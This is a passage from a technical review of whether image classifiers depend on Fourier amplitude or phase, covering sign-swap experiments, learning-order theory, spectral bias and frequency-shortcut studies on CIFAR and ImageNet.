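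The controls do not rule out a more general, geometric explanation. Researchers often compare two lists of numbers by their cosine, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For A = (3, −1, 2) and B = (−2, 4, 1), the cosine is −0.47. The mixture (−3, 1, 2), which has A's magnitudes and B's signs, has a cosine of 0.70 with B and −0.43 with A. Giving A's values B's signs has therefore moved them most of the way towards B.

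This happens whatever the numbers represent. The cosine is calculated from the products of matching entries. Since the mixture has B's signs, none of its products with B can be negative. Yıldırım proves that the cosine between the mixture and B always equals the cosine between A's magnitudes and B's magnitudes. For two long lists of independent random values from a bell curve centred on zero, this cosine is about 2/π, or 0.64, while the cosine between the mixture and A is close to zero.

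A final layer that computes class scores as weighted sums responds mainly to the direction of its input, so a mixture that points mostly towards B will usually get B's label. Yıldırım makes a related point and suggests it may be why all four networks end up with a similar code. But if signs outweigh magnitudes in almost any list of values spread around zero, the late-layer results reflect how networks store information in general and are weak evidence of which property of the picture that information came from.

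### Why ResNet-50 shows the effect only before the ReLU

Exchanging the signs of ResNet-50's hidden values had almost no effect, because the values passed from one block to the next have just gone through a ReLU. None are negative, so the graft leaves A's values practically unchanged. This made ResNet-50 look like an exception at first.

However, each block adds its result to its input just before the final ReLU, and this sum still contains both positive and negative values. When Yıldırım swapped the signs of these values between images in the late blocks, the network's prediction matched the image that supplied the signs up to 88 percent of the time.

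In the small example, the ReLU turns A = (3, −1, 2) into (3, 0, 2), B = (−2, 4, 1) into (0, 4, 1), and the mixture (−3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2). The graft therefore gives the mixture a zero in the same place as B. A value's sign before the ReLU determines whether it passes or becomes zero, and its magnitude determines how large it is if it passes. The 88 percent result therefore means that the class depends mostly on which units are active and less on how strongly they are active.

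The same fact explains why averaging the magnitudes barely affected ViT but reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to near chance. ViT's hidden values keep their signs, so they still differ from picture to picture after averaging. In ResNet-50, Yıldırım averaged values that had already passed the ReLU. Those values are never negative, so averaging their magnitudes makes them the same for every picture in the batch, and the remaining layers can't distinguish the pictures. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that ResNet-50 relies more on magnitude than ViT does. A comparable test would average the magnitudes before the ReLU and keep the signs.

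Yıldırım used another exchange to find out what information ResNet-50's last step uses. Exchanging only the DC terms of A's and B's feature maps, and therefore their means, had no effect through most of the network. The exchange began to matter in the last few blocks, and immediately before global average pooling it made the network predict B's class in 93 percent of cases. Exchanging everything except the DC terms produced the reverse pattern.

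The 93 percent follows from the design. After the exchange, the final layer receives exactly the means it would have received for B, so the network is as accurate as it is on unaltered pictures. The experiment's new finding is that, through most of the network, the class depends on how the responses are arranged across each map, and that it depends on each map's average response only near the end.

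This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ResNet-50 ends in a phase code. After a ReLU, the mean of a feature map can't be negative, so its DC term always has a phase of zero and carries information only through its amplitude. By the usual Fourier definitions, the final layer of ResNet-50 receives only amplitudes, all at frequency zero. But these are amplitudes of feature maps, and they depend partly on the phases of the original image. This is how a filter and a ReLU distinguished two signals with identical amplitude spectra in the earlier example.

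### Whether a sign is a phase

The sign of a number is its phase in a narrow sense, because positive numbers lie at an angle of 0 degrees on the complex plane and negative numbers at 180 degrees. But a picture's identity depends on how the phases of many waves relate to one another. A single hidden value has no such relations, and its sign may stand for anything the network has computed.

The sign may even represent amplitude. In the earlier example, squaring and averaging the filter's output gave 3.5 for both b = (3, 1, 0, 0) and the mixture with b's amplitudes. The same steps give 0.5 for a = (0, 0, 1, 0). If a network then subtracts 3, the result is +0.5 for b and the mixture, and −2.5 for a. The sign of this result separates a from the other two by amplitude alone. If a classifier depended on it, exchanging signs would change the predicted class, and an experimenter would count this as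 evidence that the classifier relies on phase.

Yıldırım partly accepts this point, conceding that the preprint's three definitions of phase (complex angle, Fourier phase across a feature map, and sign) amount to "a family of related codes" rather than one quantity. The agreement among the four networks spans these definitions. PRISM2D, the only network with true complex angles, is also a special case because nearly all its components preserve phase by design.

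Yıldırım also measured the effect of Fourier phase in ResNet-50's feature maps, the test that comes closest to the original question. Each feature map from image A kept its amplitudes but received the phases of the matching map from image B. When the phases were swapped near the second block, the network assigned about 70 percent of the mixtures to B's class. Since the DC terms of such maps have a phase of zero, each map kept its mean response to A, and only the spatial arrangement of the responses came from B. The effect faded in later blocks, as one would expect if the mean responses come to carry the class information.

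For a standard convolutional network, this result is better evidence than the 88 percent for signs, because phase here has its usual meaning and describes where in the picture each filter responds. But the exchange was made in maps that the network had already filtered and rectified. Changing the picture's amplitude spectrum can alter both the amplitudes and the phases of these maps, so the result does not establish that ResNet-50 would predict the phase donor's class if the exchange were made in the picture itself.

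## The case that networks learn amplitude first and phase later

Most of the experiments so far examine classifiers after training, but a network can depend on different cues early and late in training. Ricci and colleagues (2026) argue that a network first separates the classes by amplitude and only later begins to use phase. If so, some of the disagreement between the amplitude view and the phase view could come from studying networks at different points in training.

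### Why amplitude is the simpler cue

In this argument, a statistic's order is the number of pixels it involves at once, which is one for mean brightness, two for a pairwise correlation, and three or more for a higher-order correlation. In a translation-invariant collection of images, the phases matter only for the higher orders, because of the rule about shifts.

Suppose that images have one row of N pixels and that each image is equally likely to appear at any of the N possible shifts. The pairwise correlations between pixels hold the same information as the averages, over the whole collection, of the products F(k) · F(l)*, where the star marks the complex conjugate. Shifting an image by s pixels multiplies this product by exp(−2πi(k − l)s/N). This factor averages to zero over all shifts unless k and l are equal, in which case the product is the squared amplitude A(k)². The pairwise correlations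 therefore contain no information about the phases.

The phases do not cancel in a product of three Fourier coefficients. The product F(k) · F(l) · F(m) can have a non-zero average only if k + l + m is a multiple of N, and its angle is then φ(k) + φ(l) + φ(m). Shifting the image does not change this sum, so the sum describes how the three waves line up with one another, regardless of where the object is.

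Ricci and colleagues use a looser definition of translation invariance. They require only that the mean is zero and that the correlation between two pixels depends on their separation alone, with wrap-around at the image edges. This is enough for the result about pairs, but it lets their theoretical model contain a kind of phase information that fully translation-invariant images would not have.

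### Cotton and lace

Textures are useful for testing this idea because they look much the same at every position. Ricci and colleagues cut greyscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of cotton and lace, and trained a network to output 1 for cotton and −1 for lace. The network has one hidden layer of 30 units, each connected to all 256 pixels, so it has no convolutional filters.

During training, they tracked the network's error on two versions of the held-out patches, one unaltered and one with phases swapped between cotton and lace patches. Each swapped patch kept the label of the patch that supplied its amplitude, so a network that used only amplitude would do equally well on both versions.

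The error barely changed at first, then fell by a similar amount on both versions. Later, it was higher on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones. These results are averages over eight random starting points. Ricci and colleagues conclude that the network used only amplitude at first and then learned to use phase as well.

The second half of this conclusion is secure, since a network that ignored phase could not respond to the swap. The first half is less certain, because a swapped patch keeps the mean brightness of its amplitude donor. If the cotton photographs are lighter or darker than the lace ones, the network could have started by using brightness alone, before it learned any correlations between pixels. Ricci and colleagues do not report equalising the mean brightness of the patches in this experiment.

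### Learning from phase alone

To work out how hard phase is to learn, Ricci and colleagues analysed the two classes of random signals described earlier, which have the same amplitudes and differ in the phase at one frequency. The first class is Gaussian noise, in which every phase is equally likely to take any angle. A signal in the second class starts out as the same kind of noise, but its phase φ at the chosen frequency becomes

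φ + ε · sin φ + U,

where ε sets the size of the change and U is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability.

Both added terms are necessary. Adding a constant, or a random angle unrelated to φ, would leave the phase evenly spread, so the result would still be ordinary noise. The sine term makes some angles more common than others, but on its own it would also change the pairwise correlations and give the classifier an easier cue. U prevents this by spreading the favoured angles evenly around the circle in quarter turns. The two classes then have the same pairwise and third-order correlations, and first differ at the fourth order.

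The learner is a single artificial neuron that multiplies the N values of a signal by N weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. It is trained by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. To tell the classes apart, the neuron needs weights that form a wave at the altered frequency. The overlap α measures how closely the weights match this wave, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. Random weights start with an overlap of about 1/√N.

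Ricci and colleagues prove a theorem for signals with a flat spectrum, in which all waves are equally strong on average:

- With far fewer than N³ examples, the overlap tends to zero as N grows, so the neuron learns nothing.
- With far more than N³ log² N examples and a suitable step size, the overlap reaches at least some fixed positive value.

A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels has N = 1,024, so N³ is about a billion, roughly 20,000 times the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. The theorem describes the limit of very large N, so it doesn't give an exact count for a particular picture size. In a simulation with N = 100, the neuron failed with on the order of N or N² examples and succeeded with on the order of N³.

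### Where the N³ comes from

Early in training, the neuron's weights are almost unrelated to the useful wave, so learning depends on how much a small improvement lowers the loss. The loss depends on the difference between the neuron's average outputs for the two classes. Ricci and colleagues expand the expected loss in powers of α, the overlap between the weights and the wave. The first- and second-power terms vanish because the classes have the same mean and the same pairwise correlations. The third-power term vanishes too, so the first useful term is proportional to α⁴. The lowest remaining power, here 4, is called the information exponent.

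With an overlap of 1/√N, α⁴ is only 1/N², so the loss is almost flat around the starting point. Its slope, which determines how the weights change, is proportional to α³. Each example also pushes the weights in irrelevant directions, so the training steps must be small to keep this noise from overwhelming the signal. By a rough calculation in the paper's appendix, the overlap then grows by about α⁵/N per example. For N = 100, the starting overlap is 0.1 and the growth is 0.1⁵/100, or one ten-millionth. Gaining another 0.1 at this rate would take a million examples, which is N³.

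The proof relies on an earlier result by Ben Arous and others, which showed that learning takes about N to the power k − 1 examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the information exponent k is 3 or more. The N³ therefore comes from the information being fourth-order, and does not apply to all learning from phase. If two classes already differed in their third-order correlations, learning to separate them would take about N² examples.

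The model also leaves out the kind of phase information that makes an edge, because its classes differ in the position of only one wave. If images were equally likely to appear at any shift, that position would carry almost no information about the class. The model can use it only under the looser definition of translation invariance.

### Why the spectrum of photographs helps

In the cotton and lace experiment, the network began to use phase soon after it began to learn anything, without the very long delay in the theorem. Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to the spectrum, which follows the 1/f rule in photographs but is assumed to be flat in the theorem.

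Let λ be the variance of the signals along the altered wave, which is 1 for a flat spectrum. In the general formula for the loss, λ² multiplies the α⁴ term. If the altered wave is one of the strong ones, λ may grow with the size of the image. At the starting point, α⁴ is 1/N², so if λ is √N, the term is N · 1/N² = 1/N, the same size as an α² term. Ricci and colleagues therefore describe the information exponent as falling from 4 to 2, although the power of α is still 4 and it is the coefficient that has grown.

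For N = 100, the slope of the loss is now 100 times steeper. The overlap's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the slope, so the overlap grows 10,000 times faster, by about 0.001 per example. It therefore gains 0.1 in about 100 examples instead of a million.

The two classes still have identical amplitude spectra, so amplitude alone cannot distinguish them. It helps only by making some waves stronger than others. In a simulation with N = 300, six frequencies were strong in both classes, and one of the six carried the altered phase. The neuron's weights first moved towards all six waves, then towards only the one with the altered phase.

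Ricci and colleagues conjecture this speed-up, in which the neuron needs a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to N, but they have not proved it. They calculated the average direction in which the weights move, and a proof would also require the size of the random fluctuations around it. They also replaced the gradual decline of a natural spectrum with a few strong waves and a flat remainder. Even if the conjecture is correct, it applies when the informative phase belongs to a strong wave, and it predicts no comparable speed-up for phase information in the fine, weak waves of a photograph.

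### Flattened and matched amplitudes

The prediction that a natural spectrum speeds up learning from phase can be tested on real images. Ricci and colleagues trained the two-layer network on cotton and lace patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, under three conditions:

| Training images | Amplitudes | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Each image's own | Amplitude and phase |
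| Flattened | All set to 1 | Phase only |
| Matched | Lace patches receive those of cotton patches | Phase only |

With flattened amplitudes, the network took much longer to start learning. With matched amplitudes, it started considerably sooner, even though phase was still its only cue. The two conditions contain the same phases, so the difference must come from the shape of the amplitude spectrum.

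A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, such as dog, car and fungus. For this test, the experimenters subtracted each class's mean image so that the network could not use average brightness or layout. In the matched condition, they gave all images the average amplitudes. On CIFAR-100, with two different training algorithms, flattening the amplitudes again delayed learning, and giving all images the same natural amplitudes sped it up.

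These results fit those of Tan and colleagues, whose networks learned more from pictures with borrowed amplitudes than from phase-only pictures. But they measured final accuracy, while Ricci and colleagues measured how soon learning starts.

The ResNet-18 runs do not test whether a deep network learns amplitude before phase. That test requires showing the network phase-swapped pictures at intervals during training, and the experimenters did this only with the two-layer network. If anything, ResNet-18's fast early learning with matched amplitudes suggests that a convolutional network trained on photographs can begin to use phase early.

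### The order of learning in deep networks

Evidence about deep networks comes from research on a broader idea, the distributional simplicity bias. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that a classifier first uses the means and pairwise correlations of its inputs, and higher-order statistics later. They trained copies of a ResNet-18 from the same starting weights, one on CIFAR-10 and the others on artificial imitations of it, and tested them all on real CIFAR-10 images.

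The crudest imitation was random noise with the same mean and pairwise correlations as each class, in which a person sees nothing recognizable. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on this noise classified real pictures as well as one trained on real pictures. With more realistic imitations from two image generators, the networks performed equally well for about 1,000 steps with one generator and about 2,000 with the other.

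Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them during training on altered ones. In one test, they edited images of one class just enough to give them the mean and pairwise correlations of another class, then measured how often the network classified them as the second class. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, did so for more than 40 percent of the images after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. The effect faded later in training, and by the end networks often classified the altered images as the second class less frequently than guessing would.

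The pattern also held for a transformer and for a second convolutional design trained with a different algorithm, and network size made little difference. It may also extend beyond classifiers. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks trained to remove noise from images also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

In ordinary photographs, though, even simple statistics can contain phase information, so a network that learns them first isn't necessarily learning amplitude first. If most pictures of a class are bright at the top, the class's mean image is too, and its phases record that layout. A mean image has visible structure only if the phases of the pictures' waves tend to agree from picture to picture. Belrose and colleagues found that networks respond to means even earlier than to pairwise correlations. A network trained on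 CIFAR-10 may therefore use some phase information from the start of training, because it responds to each class's typical layout.

### Spectral bias is a different order

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed a better-known result that sounds similar, that deep networks learn low-frequency functions faster than high-frequency ones. Frequency here means how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, not the spatial frequency of a wave in an image.

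A function can be simple and still respond to high image frequencies. For example, a function can measure how closely an image matches a fine checkerboard by adding up the pixels on the white squares and subtracting those on the black ones. This function is linear, so it is about as simple as a function can be, but it responds to the highest frequency that the pixel grid can hold. Conversely, a network could respond only to an image's coarsest wave and still switch its answer back and forth as that wave grows stronger.

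The word "amplitude" can also mislead, because it appears in a separate finding about the order in which networks learn frequencies. In a standard demonstration, a network learns to reproduce a curve made of several sine waves. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), it fits the low-frequency waves first, whatever their amplitudes. These amplitudes describe the target curve, and the demonstration involves no images. Ricci and colleagues also separate the two questions, and study whether amplitudes are learned before phases, irrespective of frequency.

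In practice, the two kinds of frequency are partly linked. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured spectral bias in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found it sensitive to the low frequencies prevalent in natural images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that models with a stronger bias toward simple functions tend to learn low-frequency image features. Both orders of learning might have a common cause in the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur often, and that low-order statistics and low frequencies describe the most common patterns in nature well.

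### What remains at the end of training

The order of learning partly reconciles the two views. It explains how amplitude can be useful to a network that ends up depending on phase, and it suggests that a network trained too briefly is likely to fall back on amplitude. It does not explain Chen and colleagues' example, in which a network that had already learned to classify photographs called a revolver a jigsaw puzzle. Early reliance on amplitude could explain that error only if it left an effect that further training did not remove.

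On CIFAR-10, Belrose and colleagues found little trace of this kind. When accuracy on the edited images falls below 10 percent, the network rarely assigns them to the class whose mean and pairwise correlations they now have. Belrose and colleagues expect this if the network still recognises the original class, which would require higher-order statistics. This favours the phase view, but their edit changes each image as little as possible. Exchanging whole amplitude spectra is cruder and may have more effect.

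Networks do not always go on to learn the harder cue. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that image classifiers must eventually learn higher-order correlations, because means and pairwise correlations are not enough to identify the classes. This argument does not apply where a simple cue is enough. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and others in which each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and several changes to the training method made no difference, although the 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph. By analogy, a classifier whose classes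 differ clearly in amplitude, as some textures do, might never learn much from phase.

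## The case that particular frequencies matter more than the split

If a network uses whichever cue separates its classes most easily, it may rely on amplitude for some classes and phase for others. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked instead which frequencies a network uses for which classes. Their main tool is a filter that deletes some frequencies from a picture. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies up to some limit, and a high-pass filter keeps those above it.

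### From surface statistics to a high-frequency bias

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks that fail on adversarial pictures can do so well on ordinary test pictures. They suspected that training and test pictures share superficial regularities, and that networks learn these instead of concepts. They made two filtered copies each of the house-number dataset SVHN and of CIFAR-10, adjusting the filters so that a person could still recognise the objects. The low-pass copy kept only frequencies within 4.25 cycles of zero for SVHN (about 6 percent of them) and within 11 cycles for CIFAR-10 (about 37 percent). For the other copy, they deleted a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every picture.

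Jo and Bengio trained deep networks on one version of the pictures and tested them on all three. Accuracy differed between the test sets by up to 28 percentage points, and networks trained on ordinary pictures did more than 18 points worse on low-pass ones. Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 barely helped. Training on all three versions together closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that it taught the networks any concepts.

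The networks clearly depended on details that people can do without, but it is less clear whether those details are superficial. Filtering also leaves visible artefacts absent from ordinary training images, and these may cause some of the lost accuracy.

The most striking examples of this idea come from *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019; formally published in 2020), which Chen and colleagues built on. Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 cycles and gave both parts to a ResNet-18. In eight examples, the network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can make out almost nothing, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks nearly the same as the original. They selected these eight images from the test set, so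 the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

They also trained networks on one part only and tested them on ordinary pictures:

| Radius of the split | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing scores 10 percent, so the networks trained on high frequencies learned almost nothing that worked on ordinary pictures. However, ordinary pictures also contain strong low frequencies, which the training pictures lacked. The poor scores may reflect that mismatch rather than a lack of information in the high frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that high-frequency cues can be real regularities, which people can't see but which appear in both training and test pictures.

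In both studies the researchers chose the dividing line between low and high frequencies by hand. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, objected that information is not spread evenly over the spectrum, and divided the spectrum into rings of equal energy instead. Outer rings contain many more waves than inner ones because their waves are weaker. Abello and colleagues kept the DC term because removing it severely distorts a picture. They trained networks of three convolutional designs on ordinary pictures, then deleted one ring at a time from the test pictures and recorded the loss of accuracy.

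On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the middle and upper frequency rings mattered most. On two datasets of 160-pixel-wide images, one of animals and one of faces, lower frequencies tended to matter more. Network architecture changed the size of the effect but not its pattern, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues found "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias" and suspect that the pattern comes more from the data than from the networks.

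One of their results does favour the earlier claim. On all four datasets, the accuracy lost per unit of distortion was greatest when they deleted middle and high frequencies. An adversary who wants to fool a network with a barely visible change should therefore target those frequencies, even where the network gets most of its accuracy from lower ones.

### What a deleted frequency takes with it

These experiments can't settle the dispute between amplitude and phase, because deleting a frequency removes both together and keeping it keeps both.

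The earlier four-sample signals show why deleting frequencies doesn't reveal whether a classifier uses phase or amplitude. Signal b = (3, 1, 0, 0) and the mixture (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5) have the same amplitudes and differ only in phase. If we delete frequencies 1 and 3 from each, both become (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). A classifier that told them apart by phase would then fail, and an experimenter would correctly conclude that it needs frequencies 1 and 3. But a classifier that used the amplitudes at those frequencies for some other task would also fail after the same deletion.

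Separating the two would require scrambling the phases within one band while leaving its amplitudes alone, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues tried this with sixteen rebuilt training sets, but their replacement values upset the frequency balance.

### Planted frequencies

A group at the University of Twente, led by a different Wang, made the most detailed case for studying frequencies class by class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, began with artificial pictures, so that they knew exactly which frequencies distinguished the classes. They divided the spectrum of a 32 by 32 picture into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and built four datasets. Each dataset singles out one band and has four classes:

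- Class C3 contains frequencies from the singled-out band only.
- Class C1 contains frequencies from the other three bands.
- Class C0 is like C1, but every picture also contains a fixed pattern of eight frequencies, spread over the whole spectrum, that the other classes lack.
- Class C2 contains frequencies from all four bands.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked its accuracy on each class through the first 500 training steps. In all four datasets it learned C3 first, followed by C0. The order depended on what distinguished each class, and C3 came first even when it consisted only of the highest frequencies, so classifiers do not always learn low image frequencies first.

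Next, Wang and colleagues deleted two of the four bands from the test pictures. When B1 or B4 was the singled-out band, the network still recognised C2 about as often as before, using B1 and B4 alone. They interpret this as a shortcut, because C2 has frequencies in all four bands and the network needed only two. That interpretation is questionable, because when B4 is the singled-out band, C2 is the only class with randomly sampled frequencies in both B1 and B4. C1 has nothing in B4, C3 has nothing in B1, and C0 has nothing in B4 except its part of the fixed pattern. Apart from chance gaps in the sampling, even a perfect classifier could therefore use these two bands alone to tell C2 from the other classes.

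The planted cue is also an amplitude cue, because the classes differ in which waves are present. A network that ignored phase could learn C3 just as quickly.

### Comparing the spectra of real classes

For photographs, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-10, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. They first compared the classes' average amplitude spectra. At each frequency, a class gains a point for every other class with a lower average amplitude and loses one for every class with a higher average:

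score of class i at (u, v) = Σ sign(Eᵢ(u, v) − Eⱼ(u, v)), summing over all other classes j,

where Eᵢ is the mean amplitude over the pictures in class i. With three classes whose mean amplitudes are 5, 3 and 2, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. They would be the same for 500, 3 and 2, because the score records only the ranking.

Zebras and hummingbirds stood out among the ten classes. Zebras had more amplitude than most at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had less than most at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 also learned these two classes faster than the others during its first 1,200 training steps. This fits the pattern in the artificial data, but it is only a correlation across ten classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues caution in their *Supplementary material* that the score describes a dataset and should not be used to predict which class a network will learn first.

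The score ignores phase. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing Chen and colleagues' claim that networks depend on amplitude. Because the comparison relies on this claim, it cannot be evidence for it.

### Culling frequencies one at a time

To find out which frequencies a trained network uses for a class, Wang and colleagues went through the spectrum one frequency at a time:

1. Delete one frequency from all test pictures of the class and measure how much the network's loss, its measure of error, goes up.
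2. Repeat this for every frequency, and rank the frequencies by the increase.
3. Keep the top 5 percent and discard the rest. The result is the class's dominant frequency map.
4. Filter the pictures of all ten classes with this map, and let the network classify them.
5. Record how many pictures of the class it still recognises, and how many pictures of other classes it now assigns to this class.

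If both numbers are high, they say that the network has learned a frequency shortcut, meaning a small set of frequencies that suffices for it to recognise the class. Some of the results were as follows:

| Network | Class | Recognised in full | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other classes' filtered pictures given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
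| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Zebra | 94% | 16% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 94% | 70% | 22.9% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |

These are exceptions, as the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised at most 14 percent of the filtered pictures for six of the ten classes. The frequencies that suffice also vary with the network and its training. ResNet-50 has a much weaker zebra shortcut than ResNet-18, but it has one for airliners. Training with altered textures, meant to make networks rely on shape, removed the zebra shortcut and produced one for Siamese cats. A transformer recognised 92 percent of container ships from the frequencies that mattered to the texture-trained ResNet-18, which suggests that the cue is in the pictures and isn't specific to one network.

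The most extreme case is a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix, a method that blends several distorted versions of each picture. Given only 1 percent of the frequencies, it recognised 94 percent of container ships, but it also labelled 64 percent of all other pictures "container ship". There are nine other pictures for every ship, so about six "container ship" labels were wrong for each one that was right. The network has to choose one of ten labels even for a picture that is nearly empty. It may give the label "container ship" to any faint pattern of horizontal and vertical lines, which is what the highest-ranked frequencies look like. The experiment therefore does not show that the network ignores all other frequencies in an ordinary photograph of a ship.

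Another demonstration blends two whole photographs. A network labelled a photograph of a person in zebra-striped clothes "zebra" with 99.8 percent confidence, and a photograph of a horse "ox" with 93.7 percent (ImageNet-10 has no horse class). It labelled a blend of 60 percent horse and 40 percent clothes "zebra" with 97.3 percent confidence, so for this pair the stripes affected the label more than the animal's shape did.

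### The illusion of generalisation

Testing a network on new kinds of pictures should reveal whether it relies on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues collected a second test set, ImageNet-SCT, with ten classes related to the original ones. Each class has 70 pictures in seven styles, including cartoons, sketches, sculptures and toys. Some of the new classes have the cue that the network had learned, such as fishing vessels, whose texture is similar to that of container ships. Others lack it, such as horses, which have the shape of zebras but not the stripes.

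The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 36.7 percent of these pictures correctly, including 42.9 percent of the fishing vessels and 2.9 percent of the horses. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut can create an illusion of generalisation. If the new pictures happen to contain the cue, the network does well on them, and an evaluator may overestimate how broadly it can recognise the class.

The warning is sound in principle, but the results only partly support it. Fishing vessels scored above average for five of the six networks tested. Tabby cats, which were meant to share the shape cue of Siamese cats, scored above average only for the network trained with altered textures, and by less than half a point. The best class for the ordinary ResNet-18 was fire trucks, at 61.4 percent, though the researchers had found no shortcut for that class. A score somewhat above average is therefore weak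 evidence that a network is using a shortcut.

### All thousand ImageNet classes

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and misses frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) replaced it with a random search for the full ImageNet in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* They divide the spectrum into large patches, keep a random 60 percent of them, and measure the network's loss on each class. After hundreds of draws, they take the best selections for each class, divide them into smaller patches, and again keep 60 percent. Six rounds leave 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, of the frequencies. One search takes about nine days, and they estimate that testing frequencies one at a time would take almost a year.

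They also changed the definition. A class now counts as a shortcut class if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its filtered pictures, whatever it does with the pictures of other classes. For four networks, the number of shortcut classes out of 1,000 was as follows:

| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% recognised | More than 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
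| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT (transformer with convolutional layers) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

So many classes have a weak frequency shortcut and very few have a strong one. The counts also depend on how thorough the search is. With the old method, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10 recognised 8 percent of airliners and 2 percent of oxen from their dominant frequencies. With the new search, it recognised 88 and 90 percent. The new search looks for any selection of frequencies that works, so a success proves that some small set is enough, but not that the network normally uses that set, since several sets might work equally well. In repeated searches on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that different frequencies could produce similar-looking patterns.

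Only "window screen" passed the 90 percent mark for ResNet-18. The network recognised 66 percent of window screens in full pictures and 94 percent in filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut keeps the network from learning other features. But without a count of false positives, it is equally possible that the filter makes almost any picture look like a mesh.

Their comparison of test sets is more informative. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, newly collected photographs and pictures with common corruptions, networks did better on shortcut classes than on the other classes. This alone proves little, because classes that a network recognises from 5 percent of the frequencies are probably easy. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions, networks did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others. Easy classes should stay easy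 unless the new pictures lack whatever made them easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that renditions lack the natural textures on which the shortcuts depend.

Relying heavily on frequency shortcuts did not make a network worse overall. CCT had by far the most shortcut classes, but it matched ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, at about 80 percent, and beat it on corrupted ones, with 57.7 percent against 48.9. Wang and colleagues think that CCT learns the easy frequencies without neglecting other features, but the two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show it.

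### Low frequencies in pictures of texture

In all of these studies the classes are mostly objects. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied pictures without a central object, such as microscope images of colon tissue, samples of fabric and photographs of the ground. A fourth task was distinguishing photographs from AI-generated images. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers, and grouped its coefficients into diagonals from coarse to fine.

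They ran a retraining test and a removal test. In the retraining test, they deleted the coarsest diagonals from both the training and the test pictures and trained a new ResNet-50, then repeated this with more and more diagonals removed. In the removal test, they kept a trained network unchanged and deleted one diagonal at a time from the test pictures.

Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy on all four texture tasks, by up to 10 percent. On colon tissue, accuracy rose from 84 to 88 percent, close to the 90 percent of a specialised model with more than ten times as many parameters. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. In the removal test, ordinary networks depended heavily on the same low frequencies whose deletion improved accuracy. The lowest frequency alone accounted for 28 percent of accuracy on the ground photographs and 24 percent on colon tissue.

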